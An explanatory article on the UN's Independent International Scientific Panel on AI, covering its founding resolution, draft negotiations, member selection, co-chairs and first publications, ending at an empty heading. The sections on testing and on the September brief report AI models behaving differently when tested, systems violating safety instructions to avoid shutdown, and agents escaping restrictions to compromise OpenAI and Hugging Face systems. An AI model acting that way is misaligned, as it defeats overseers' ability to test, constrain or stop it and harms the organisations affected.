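# The United Nations Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

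## How the Panel was created and what it may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who review research on AI for the member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity and do not represent governments or employers. The Panel covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a shorter brief on a single subject in September, and its next annual report is due in May 2027.

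The Panel produces a scientific assessment, a structured review of existing research. It runs no experiments of its own. It weighs the studies on a question against each other and sets out what researchers know, how firmly they know it and where they disagree. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the Panel describes its task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The best-known scientific assessments are the reviews of climate research by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN-backed body whose members are governments.

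### From an advisory body to a resolution

The idea for the Panel came from the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the body in October 2023 for 12 months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' page on *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report. In the report, the body argued that governments needed impartial information to offset the knowledge that only companies with expensive AI laboratories have. It also counted 118 countries that were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

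The Advisory Body's first recommendation was a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030), and ad hoc reports on new risks or gaps in governance. Its second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could discuss the findings. It compared the two to the IPCC and the UN climate conference.

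Member states took up both ideas in September 2024 in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation. They committed to creating the Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance but did not decide how large the Panel would be, who would choose its members or what it would publish. Two co-facilitators were to settle these terms with the member states, and in November 2024 the President of the Assembly appointed Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica to the role (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025).

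Consultations began in January 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* calendar lists a first full text, the "zero draft", on 19 March and four revisions by 17 July. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) then placed the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a state objects by a deadline. They set the deadline for 1 p.m. the next day. The final resolution differs from that draft in several places, so negotiations evidently continued. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote.

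### What changed between the drafts

The co-facilitators started with a wider mandate. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which they issued in February to sum up the first consultations, called for the Panel to scan the horizon for future developments, give early warnings and initiate "targeted research on capacity-building gaps". The final text contains none of this wording.

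The Panel's structure changed too. The details below on the two earliest drafts come from the International Chamber of Commerce's response, ICC (2025), which reproduces the zero draft, and from two summaries by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy: *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The details on later versions come from the second, third and fourth revisions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, and from the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

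| Draft (2025) | Members and who picks them | Leadership | Updates to the General Assembly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Expert Committee of 20, which the Secretary-General appoints; Advisory Committee of 40, which the Assembly elects | Two chairs of the Expert Committee, whom the Secretary-General appoints | No provision | ICC, CADE |
| Revision 1, 15 May | 40; an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 picks them | Two Co-Chairs and three Vice-Chairs, with seats for the regional groups | Twice a year, to a new "Plenary on AI" | CADE |
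| Revision 2, 4 June | 40; the Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call and the Assembly appoints | Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country; up to three Vice-Chairs | Once a year | United Nations |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As before, with at most two members of one nationality | As before | Up to twice a year | United Nations |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As before, but the cap applies to affiliation, not nationality | As before | Up to twice a year, with the Co-Chairs | United Nations |
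| Final text, 26 August | As before, with the cap on both nationality and affiliation | As before | As before | UN General Assembly |

Under the zero draft, a core of 20 experts would have overseen everything the Panel published, while the other 40 contributed. The final text gives all members equal status. A proposed Plenary on AI, a permanent subsidiary of the Assembly that would have discussed the Panel's work and given it input, was dropped within three weeks of being proposed.

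Smaller edits did more to define what the Panel may do. The ICC, which represents business, had asked for a clear statement that the Panel "does not conduct new research". The first revision limited the Panel to synthesising and analysing existing research, though other participants may well have wanted this too. The second revision added the word "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The word "capabilities", which the zero draft had listed alongside opportunities, risks and impacts, was removed. This deletion has had little effect. The Panel presents its preliminary report as an assessment of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and it could hardly judge how a system might affect people without first establishing its capabilities.

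### The Panel's tasks and the Global Dialogue

Paragraph 1 of the resolution requires the Panel to issue one summary report a year and allows it to add thematic briefs, which are shorter publications on one subject. Read literally, the wording makes the briefs part of the annual report, but the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel describes them as separate, and the Panel has treated them that way. The members elect the Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs from among themselves. On 3 March 2026 they chose as Co-Chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Co-Chairs meet the full General Assembly up to twice a year to report progress and hear the views of states.

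The annual report is presented at the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that the same resolution created. The meeting lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. It also includes a plenary, a segment for senior government figures and discussions on themes such as the safety of AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries. After a launch event in September 2025, the first full session was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days after the preliminary report came out.

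The Global Dialogue makes no binding rules either, and states weakened its output as they negotiated. The third revision of the text provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the fourth for a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* calls this the most significant change from the fourth revision and notes that the earlier plan for a resolution was contentious. The Panel therefore reports to a forum for discussion, and governments would have to take any decision elsewhere.

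### "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"

The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and does not define the phrase. In practice, it means that the Panel informs governments' choices without telling them which to make. The Panel considers relevance to policy when choosing questions, and it may describe the effects a policy tends to have but not recommend that governments adopt it. Such a recommendation would depend on how much people care about each effect, which research cannot settle for them.

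The Co-Chairs had to apply the distinction when they presented the preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. Ressa later cited a directly relevant finding, that developers restrict their most powerful systems according to thresholds they set themselves, with no external verification. As the Co-Chairs interpret the Panel's role, a report can include that finding but cannot call for a new inspectorate.

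Bengio gave two reasons for the Panel not to make recommendations. He argued that truth and preferences are different kinds of things and that truth suffers when they mix. He also said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and so "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence. Ressa added that restraint keeps the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". A reporter from Agence France-Presse objected that the IPCC had also mostly described the science 30 years ago, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate, and that scientists, including the two Co-Chairs, remain free to argue for policies outside the Panel. This is a fair answer about the division of labour, but it relies heavily on the Dialogue, and states had diluted the Dialogue's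 output during the 2025 negotiations.

It is also unclear whether the Panel can inform policy without prescribing it. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that the issues before the Panel are not purely scientific. Ressa's own summary of the report lends the objection some support. She told reporters that the report's strongest "directional claim" was that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. Calling one policy shift the most urgent means ranking policies, which on a strict definition is prescription, or very close to it.

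The Panel's assessments are also easy to confuse with advice. The Jakarta Post's *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025) called the Panel an "advisory body", and even the UN's FAQ refers once to "the Panel's advice". The term fits the High-Level Advisory Body, which, unlike the Panel, was asked to recommend institutions to the Secretary-General.

The Panel does not regulate AI and cannot set rules, enforce standards or inspect companies. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. This complaint is wrong about the Panel's powers. It applies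 slightly more to the Dialogue, where common understandings could eventually become norms.

Because the Panel may not do new research, it cannot run its own tests if AI companies do not publish what they know about their systems. It can only report that the evidence is missing. The FAQ nonetheless describes the Panel as an "early-warning system", a function that the negotiators left out of the resolution. The Panel can still warn governments, but only on evidence that others have already produced.

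### The military exclusion

The wording that excludes military AI from the Panel's work became stricter over six weeks. The second revision only recalled that the Compact sets its goals "in the non-military domain". Under the third, the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", which "do not refer to" AI for military purposes, and the Assembly kept that version. Under the June wording, a member could have argued that the Compact's scope did not bind the Panel's choice of topics, but the final wording rules out that argument.

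The sentence is in the preamble, and the resolution defines neither "military domain" nor "military purposes". On any reading, the sentence excludes autonomous weapons, software that selects targets, and AI in military command, but it is less clear whether it excludes borderline uses.

If a terrorist cell used a commercial chatbot to help it produce a pathogen, the cell would not be an armed force and the chatbot would be a civilian product, so the case would fall within the Panel's remit, and Bengio mentioned "bio-risks" at the July briefing. If a state weapons programme used the same chatbot to help it produce a pathogen, the purpose would be military and the Panel would have to exclude it. But how much the chatbot helps someone without the training is nearly the same scientific question in both cases, and the Panel can answer it for the first. It is less clear whether the remit would cover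 an insurgent army that holds territory.

The exclusion of military uses is harder to apply to a model that both hospitals and armed forces use. The Panel can assess the model's general properties, such as how often it errs and how easily an attacker can subvert it, and armed forces can read those findings. It can also assess the hospital's use of the model, but not the army's. If the clearest record of a model's failures came from a battlefield trial, a strict reading of "do not refer to" would keep that record out of a chapter on civilian reliability. Some effects of AI are also both civilian and military. At the July briefing Bengio warned that fast progress could turn economic power, "military power" and influence over public opinion into tools of domination, and a study of how AI concentrates power would be incomplete without military power.

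The drafts contain no reasons for excluding military AI, but the UN's other work on AI suggests some. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes "a clear separation" within the UN between the governance of military and civilian AI. Government experts have worked on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, and in December 2025 the General Assembly voted to hold informal exchanges on other military uses. A Panel with a military remit would have overlapped with both. It would probably also have prevented the resolution from passing by consensus, since five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against the December text and five abstained.

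The High-Level Advisory Body had not drawn this line between civilian and military AI. It named autonomous weapons among its concerns and said the UN's disarmament office, which works on AI in military systems, could contribute to the policy dialogue. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) examines how civilian AI can threaten peace even if no army adopts it. The Panel may examine such risks as long as the use stays civilian. None of the military AI processes that Bruun and colleagues describe provides a standing scientific review like the Panel's, so governments negotiate over autonomous weapons without a comparable shared account of the evidence.

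### The 2027 review

Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference during the high-level review of the Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027. The second revision had required a review (the Panel "shall be reviewed"), but the final text makes the decision optional. It does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The resolution sets no end date for the Panel, the UN's FAQ calls it a "standing" mechanism, and the first members' terms run until 11 February 2029, which suggests that it would continue. States that want to widen or narrow its mandate, or close the Panel, can argue for that at the review.

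## How the 40 members were chosen

Anyone with the right expertise who did not work for the UN system could apply to join the Panel. The Secretary-General's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, the post was unpaid, and applicants had to fill in an online form and email a résumé in English of at most three pages. The call covered AI research, the use of AI in areas such as health and agriculture, and "related fields" such as ethics, law and the study of AI's effects on the economy. More than 2,600 applications came from over 140 countries, or roughly 65 for each of the 40 seats.

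The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. All three reviewers are UN bodies, so the review was not independent of the UN, though it may have been independent of governments and companies. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies is part of Guterres's own administration and now coordinates the Panel's Secretariat. The UN's FAQ describes two steps, an assessment of every candidate on merit and then a choice of 40 that also took account of discipline, region, gender and level of development.

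On 4 February 2026 Guterres recommended 40 people for the 40 seats. The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so no state could accept some candidates and reject others. On 12 February it appointed all 40 for a term ending on 11 February 2029.

### Nominations by governments

Member states nominated candidates before the Secretary-General recommended the 40 members to the General Assembly. Some accounts also use "nominated" to mean the Secretary-General's recommendation. UN Geneva's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) describes the 40 as experts "nominated to the General Assembly", and IISD (2026), a sustainable-development institute, reports "two nominations" each for China, Germany and the United States.

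The UN General Assembly's resolution told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but did not define the phrase. In the ordinary sense of the phrase, he had to take the nominations into account but could still pass over any nominee. The open call describes no separate route for governments' candidates and excluded anyone who did not submit the form and résumé, so nominees apparently had to apply like everyone else.

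Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he writes that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The phrase "due consideration" looks like a compromise between these positions.

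Without a list of nominees, nobody outside the process can check whether a government's backing improved a candidate's chances. Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia put forward, was the only state nominee identified in the Assembly's debate on the appointments. Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates welcomed the members from their countries at a meeting with the Co-Chairs in June, according to the machine-generated transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), but this does not show that those governments had nominated them.

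### How the rules shaped the list

The resolution contains two hard limits. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and no member may be a UN employee. The nationality limit alone would have allowed a Panel from just 20 countries. Guterres spread the seats much more widely: the UN's *Panel Members* page lists 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. (Ressa told the Assembly in June that members came from 33 countries, which does not match the list.)

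The affiliation limit affected universities more than companies. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum. Four members work mainly for large US technology companies, but each works for a different one, so the limit does not apply to them as a group. The resolution does not define "affiliation", although some members have more than one. Silvio Savarese, for example, is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. None of the 40 biographies lists a UN agency as a current employer.

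The other requirements, gender and regional balance, can be met to different degrees. The Panel is almost evenly balanced by gender, with 19 women and 21 men. Its regional balance depends on the measure. The table below counts members by UN regional group and compares each count with the seats the group would have if seats were proportional to its number of member states. The United States is counted in the Western group, where it is formally an observer.

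| UN regional group | Members | Seats in proportion to number of states | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 11 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 5 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 7 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
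| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 6 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |

By this measure the Western group has two and a half times its share, and every other group has less than its share. A measure based on where AI research takes place would probably give the Western group and China more seats and Africa fewer. The resolution calls for both "outstanding expertise" and geographical balance without ranking them, so Guterres had to decide how much weight to give each.

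The Secretary-General also had wide discretion in other respects. The resolution sets no minimum for any region or discipline and no limit on the number of members from industry, and it does not specify how to count people with two nationalities.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 member states did not vote. AP (2026) reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

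The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. Besides its complaint about overreach, its representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead. She also criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel.

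The complaint about transparency has some basis. The UN published the call, the criteria and the final list, but in its accounts of the process it did not identify the governments' nominees or explain how it weighed expertise against balance. It could hardly have published its assessments of 2,600 people, many of whom would not have wanted their rejection made public, but it could much more easily have listed the governments' nominees.

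The membership list gives less support to the worry about authoritarian influence. Nationals of China and Russia hold three of the 40 seats, and Bengio told the Assembly in June that no member can veto the majority view. Before the vote, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told UN News (2026) that scientists from around the world worked together even during the Cold War. Ressa said in June that the Panel had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues, though as a member she is not a neutral observer.

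Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Neznamov. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), Ukraine's representative said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and warned of a potential conflict of interest. On the UN's list, he is described more narrowly as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, and also as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission.

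Under the resolution, ties to a government do not disqualify a member, and other members besides Neznamov have them. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. If applied to every member, Ukraine's objection could therefore exclude several others, though Ukraine was presumably concerned about the Russian state in particular.

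States that supported the Panel also made requests of its members. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, called on the members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it described as "essential to its legitimacy". The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

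China asked the Panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development and to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure. Iran said the voice of developing countries "must be heard". Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list. Both Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke on behalf of the developing countries' bloc, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

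### The Co-Chairs

The members elected Bengio and Ressa at their first meeting, held online on 3 March. Bengio is a man from Canada and Ressa is a woman from the Philippines, so their election satisfies both the rule on developed and developing countries and the resolution's call for geographical and gender balance.

Bengio and Ressa have very different backgrounds. Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and founded the Montreal research institute Mila. He is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and chaired the International AI Safety Report, an earlier review of research on the capabilities and risks of AI. Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler and came to AI through online disinformation. She told the Assembly that she had once received an average of 90 hate messages an hour and had then faced legal cases.

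The Panel may also elect up to three Vice-Chairs, but the UN lists none. The Co-Chairs come from the Western and Asia-Pacific groups, so nobody from Africa, Eastern Europe, or Latin America and the Caribbean holds an elected post on the Panel. Three Vice-Chairs would be enough to give each of those regions one post.

Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the Panel's report emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, mirroring "the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". Bengio is an obvious example. The article criticises the Panel for not explaining how it ranked its topics, which leaves readers unable to tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgement or a side effect of the Panel's membership. It does not question anyone's integrity.

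Bengio told the Assembly that the whole Panel chose the themes of its seven working groups. Most of the themes concern social issues, such as the economy, human rights and child safety, rather than the technology itself. Choosing the themes together makes it less likely that one or two people set the agenda, but it does not explain why some subjects received more space than others.

### Missing disciplines and places

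In June, Ressa described the members as "physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers, economists". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, counted two physicists and only one member each from philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. It found "a clear bias towards computer science and engineering". Only one biography on the UN's list mentions a career in economics, that of Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

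This imbalance is partly due to the selection criteria, which put expertise in AI first. The Panel would need many computer scientists in any case to judge what AI systems can do. But it also has to assess effects on jobs, productivity and development, where much of the relevant research is in economics, and it has only one economist. The Panel can fill gaps by consulting outside experts informally, and Bengio said in June that it might set up a mechanism for this. These experts can supply evidence, but they do not have a member's say in the final text.

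The geographical criticism is about where members have studied and worked. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* found that most members were educated in North America or Europe and had worked mainly in the Global North. The article warns that the Global South will suffer if representation on paper hides this pattern.

The biographies largely support this. Eight members hold or have retired from posts at US universities, but only two of them are listed as US nationals. The other six are nationals of Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Of the eight African members, four are professors in Europe or North America. At least three work in Africa: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Vukosi Marivate is at the University of Pretoria, and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende is at Makerere University in Uganda.

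The Montreal AI Ethics Institute replies that a person's home country and workplace only partly describe them, and that this complexity improves the science. Ressa made a similar point when she called many members "hybrid", people who live in one country but move between several. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. A scientist who has left a country may know its problems better than any foreign colleague, and may have access to computing power and journals that are scarce there.

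But this reply works better for some subjects than for others. A Senegalese researcher at Princeton can study how well a language model handles Wolof, but it is much easier to learn on the spot how a district hospital copes with a diagnostic tool when the power fails. For questions best studied locally, the Panel relies on fewer people than its 37 nationalities suggest, and it has no members from Central America, Central Asia or the Pacific island states. The resolution limits how many members may share a nationality but sets no condition on where they live.

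## What the Panel has published and how sound its assessments are

The Panel has published two assessments, the preliminary report of 1 July 2026 and a thematic brief of 21 September. It produced the report in about three months. After their first meeting in March, the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, according to the report's closing pages. At the July briefing, Ressa said the members wrote it in "about a month and a half" and that the report's figures ran through May.

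The Panel calls the report preliminary because it is meant as a baseline for later briefs and annual reports, and for a wider consultation with outside experts after publication. The Panel's account of its methods mentions no outside review before publication. UN News' *‘The science is here’* nonetheless quotes the UN envoy Amandeep Gill as saying that the realities in the report are "independently verified". This overstates what the members did, because they read and weighed other people's studies but did not check the results themselves.

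The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. (The disclaimer describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous".) Ressa called the result "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". These descriptions are not quite compatible, because if members may reject individual points, then not everyone agrees with some of them, and readers cannot tell which.

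### The main findings and the evidence for them

The report covers seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Its central claim is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it.

The most direct evidence of progress is test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the top score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel warns that scores may be inflated because models may have memorised published answers. It also warns that many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model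 from a better one, which would hide progress.

The Panel also cites the length of the software tasks that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures length by the time a human expert would need, and this has doubled every four to seven months. The range seems to reflect faster recent progress, since a chart in the report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. The tasks are in software engineering and research, so the trend is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

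The Panel reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The estimate leaves out clusters that researchers do not know about. A caption elsewhere in the report describes the figure as a share of "global artificial intelligence compute capacity", which is a broader claim. The conclusion that AI is concentrated in the United States and China does not depend on the exact share, because US institutions also produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

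Studies of AI's effect on jobs conflict. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish researchers found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. This may be true, but only the US figure is limited to the youngest workers, so age or method could also explain the difference. Bengio was more cautious in July, saying that the effect on young people was still small for the labour market as a whole and that such studies take a year or two to complete.

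Some of the best evidence in the report is about benefits. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, and those who used a version that gave guided hints did 127% better. But the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed in a later assessment, and the guided version reduced this harm. The experiment supports the Panel's view that benefits depend on how people design and use a system.

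Other claims about education have weaker support. The Panel states that well-designed AI tools have produced gains when teachers were well prepared, but it cites a 2017 article on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops.

### Testing and control

The Panel finds independent evaluation weak. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. AI systems undergo no outside assessment equivalent to that for medicines and aircraft. Some models may also detect a test and behave differently, so even an honest developer could get a misleading result.

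The Panel also concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design such experiments to provoke this behaviour, so the results show that it is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

The conclusion is plausible, but in one place the Panel supports it with *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. *Corrigibility* set out the problem of building a system that accepts correction from its operators. It predates today's language models, so it cannot show which methods exist in 2026.

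### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time research produces firm results, it may be too late to prevent a harm. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". Ressa told reporters that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. A premature rule can also do harm, so the dilemma does not show that governments should act early in any particular case. Guterres went further than the Panel when he told governments "do not wait" at the launch.

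The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes three ways to shorten the delay. Researchers can build tests in which a system has to carry out tasks rather than answer questions. They can also study a model's internal workings for signs of dangerous behaviour. Developers and regulators can track how systems behave after release, for example through incident reports. But task-based tests cost more than question-based ones, outsiders need deeper access to study closed models, and developers cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded.

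The report also lists questions on which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including whether time savings on individual tasks add up to growth in the whole economy, how AI will affect jobs, how much it helps non-state actors create pandemics, and how much it harms the environment. Economic forecasts vary widely. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

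The Panel also lists as a gap that it found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work. This affects the rest of the report, where the Panel calls current instruments "insufficient" in one chapter and writes in another that "most instruments needed already exist". Both statements could be true if governments apply good instruments badly, but the little evidence the Panel found cannot establish that either.

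The report's figures also go out of date quickly. Ressa told the July briefing that numbers ending in May already felt "like a while ago". Over the 16 months the Panel describes, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 2.3 percentage points a month on average. At that pace, the top score would be more than 25 points above the report's figure of 45% by May 2027, when the Panel's next annual report is due.

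### Reception at the Global Dialogue

The Panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue a few days after publishing it. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), governments, companies and researchers there emphasised adaptable rules, the digital divide, cooperation on technology, and human rights. These themes overlap more with the Panel's findings on inequality than with its warnings about control. A longer Chinese account for the same agency, by Wang and Chen (2026), calls the report an important reference for the discussion. Neither article mentions a decision that governments made because of the report.

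Wang and Chen also describe a presentation by Haitao Song, a Panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. He said that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its security and set standards, which matches the report. He added that China was using the UN to build this capacity. That remark is closer to praise for a government's policy than to a Panel finding, though Xinhua, China's state news agency, may have chosen to highlight it. Still, the example shows how easily a member presenting the Panel's findings can mix in personal views.

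### The September brief

The first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines a single incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief's web page, the Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It did not investigate the incident itself, which kept it within its mandate to analyse existing work.

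Under the brief's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" it. The "or" makes this definition broad, since losing any one of these abilities is enough. OpenAI's restrictions failed to constrain the agents, so the incident arguably qualifies, even though people eventually stopped it. The Panel more cautiously calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control.

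In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This adds to the preliminary report, whose example of systems resisting shutdown came from laboratory results.

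The Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not show that people can control more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It also concludes that failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and one incident would not be enough to estimate a probability. The Panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The press release goes further than the brief with the statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a broad claim to base largely on one incident.

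The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and planned to post updates. It appears to be the only brief so far, as the Panel's website listed no other at the end of September.

### Whether the Panel has avoided giving recommendations

One passage in the preliminary report may break the rule against prescribing policy. After listing summits, standards bodies and other places where AI developers talk to governments, the Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting a continuous dialogue of this kind that includes every country.

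Taken alone, the phrase is close to a recommendation but probably acceptable, because it leaves other options open and the Panel adds that the platform would complement existing venues. But "promising" is a favourable judgement, and the Panel neither cites evidence for it nor compares the platform with alternatives on cost, speed or developers' willingness to take part. The Panel also writes in the preceding point that "more sustained processes are needed", and together the two passages amount to a mild recommendation. The UN created the Panel, so the Panel should be especially careful when it favours a UN solution. It favours one again when it writes that financing, including a Global Fund on AI that Guterres proposed, "may help" countries pool resources.

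Other sentences are more clearly prescriptive. The Panel writes that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". Many readers would agree, but both statements go beyond describing what different policies would do.

In the brief, the Panel follows its mandate more closely by reviewing practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers. But the publicity made these options sound like recommendations to governments. In the press release, Panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", and Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a republished UN News story, reports that the Panel itself "called" for safeguards to be adapted.

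### Criticisms of the preliminary report

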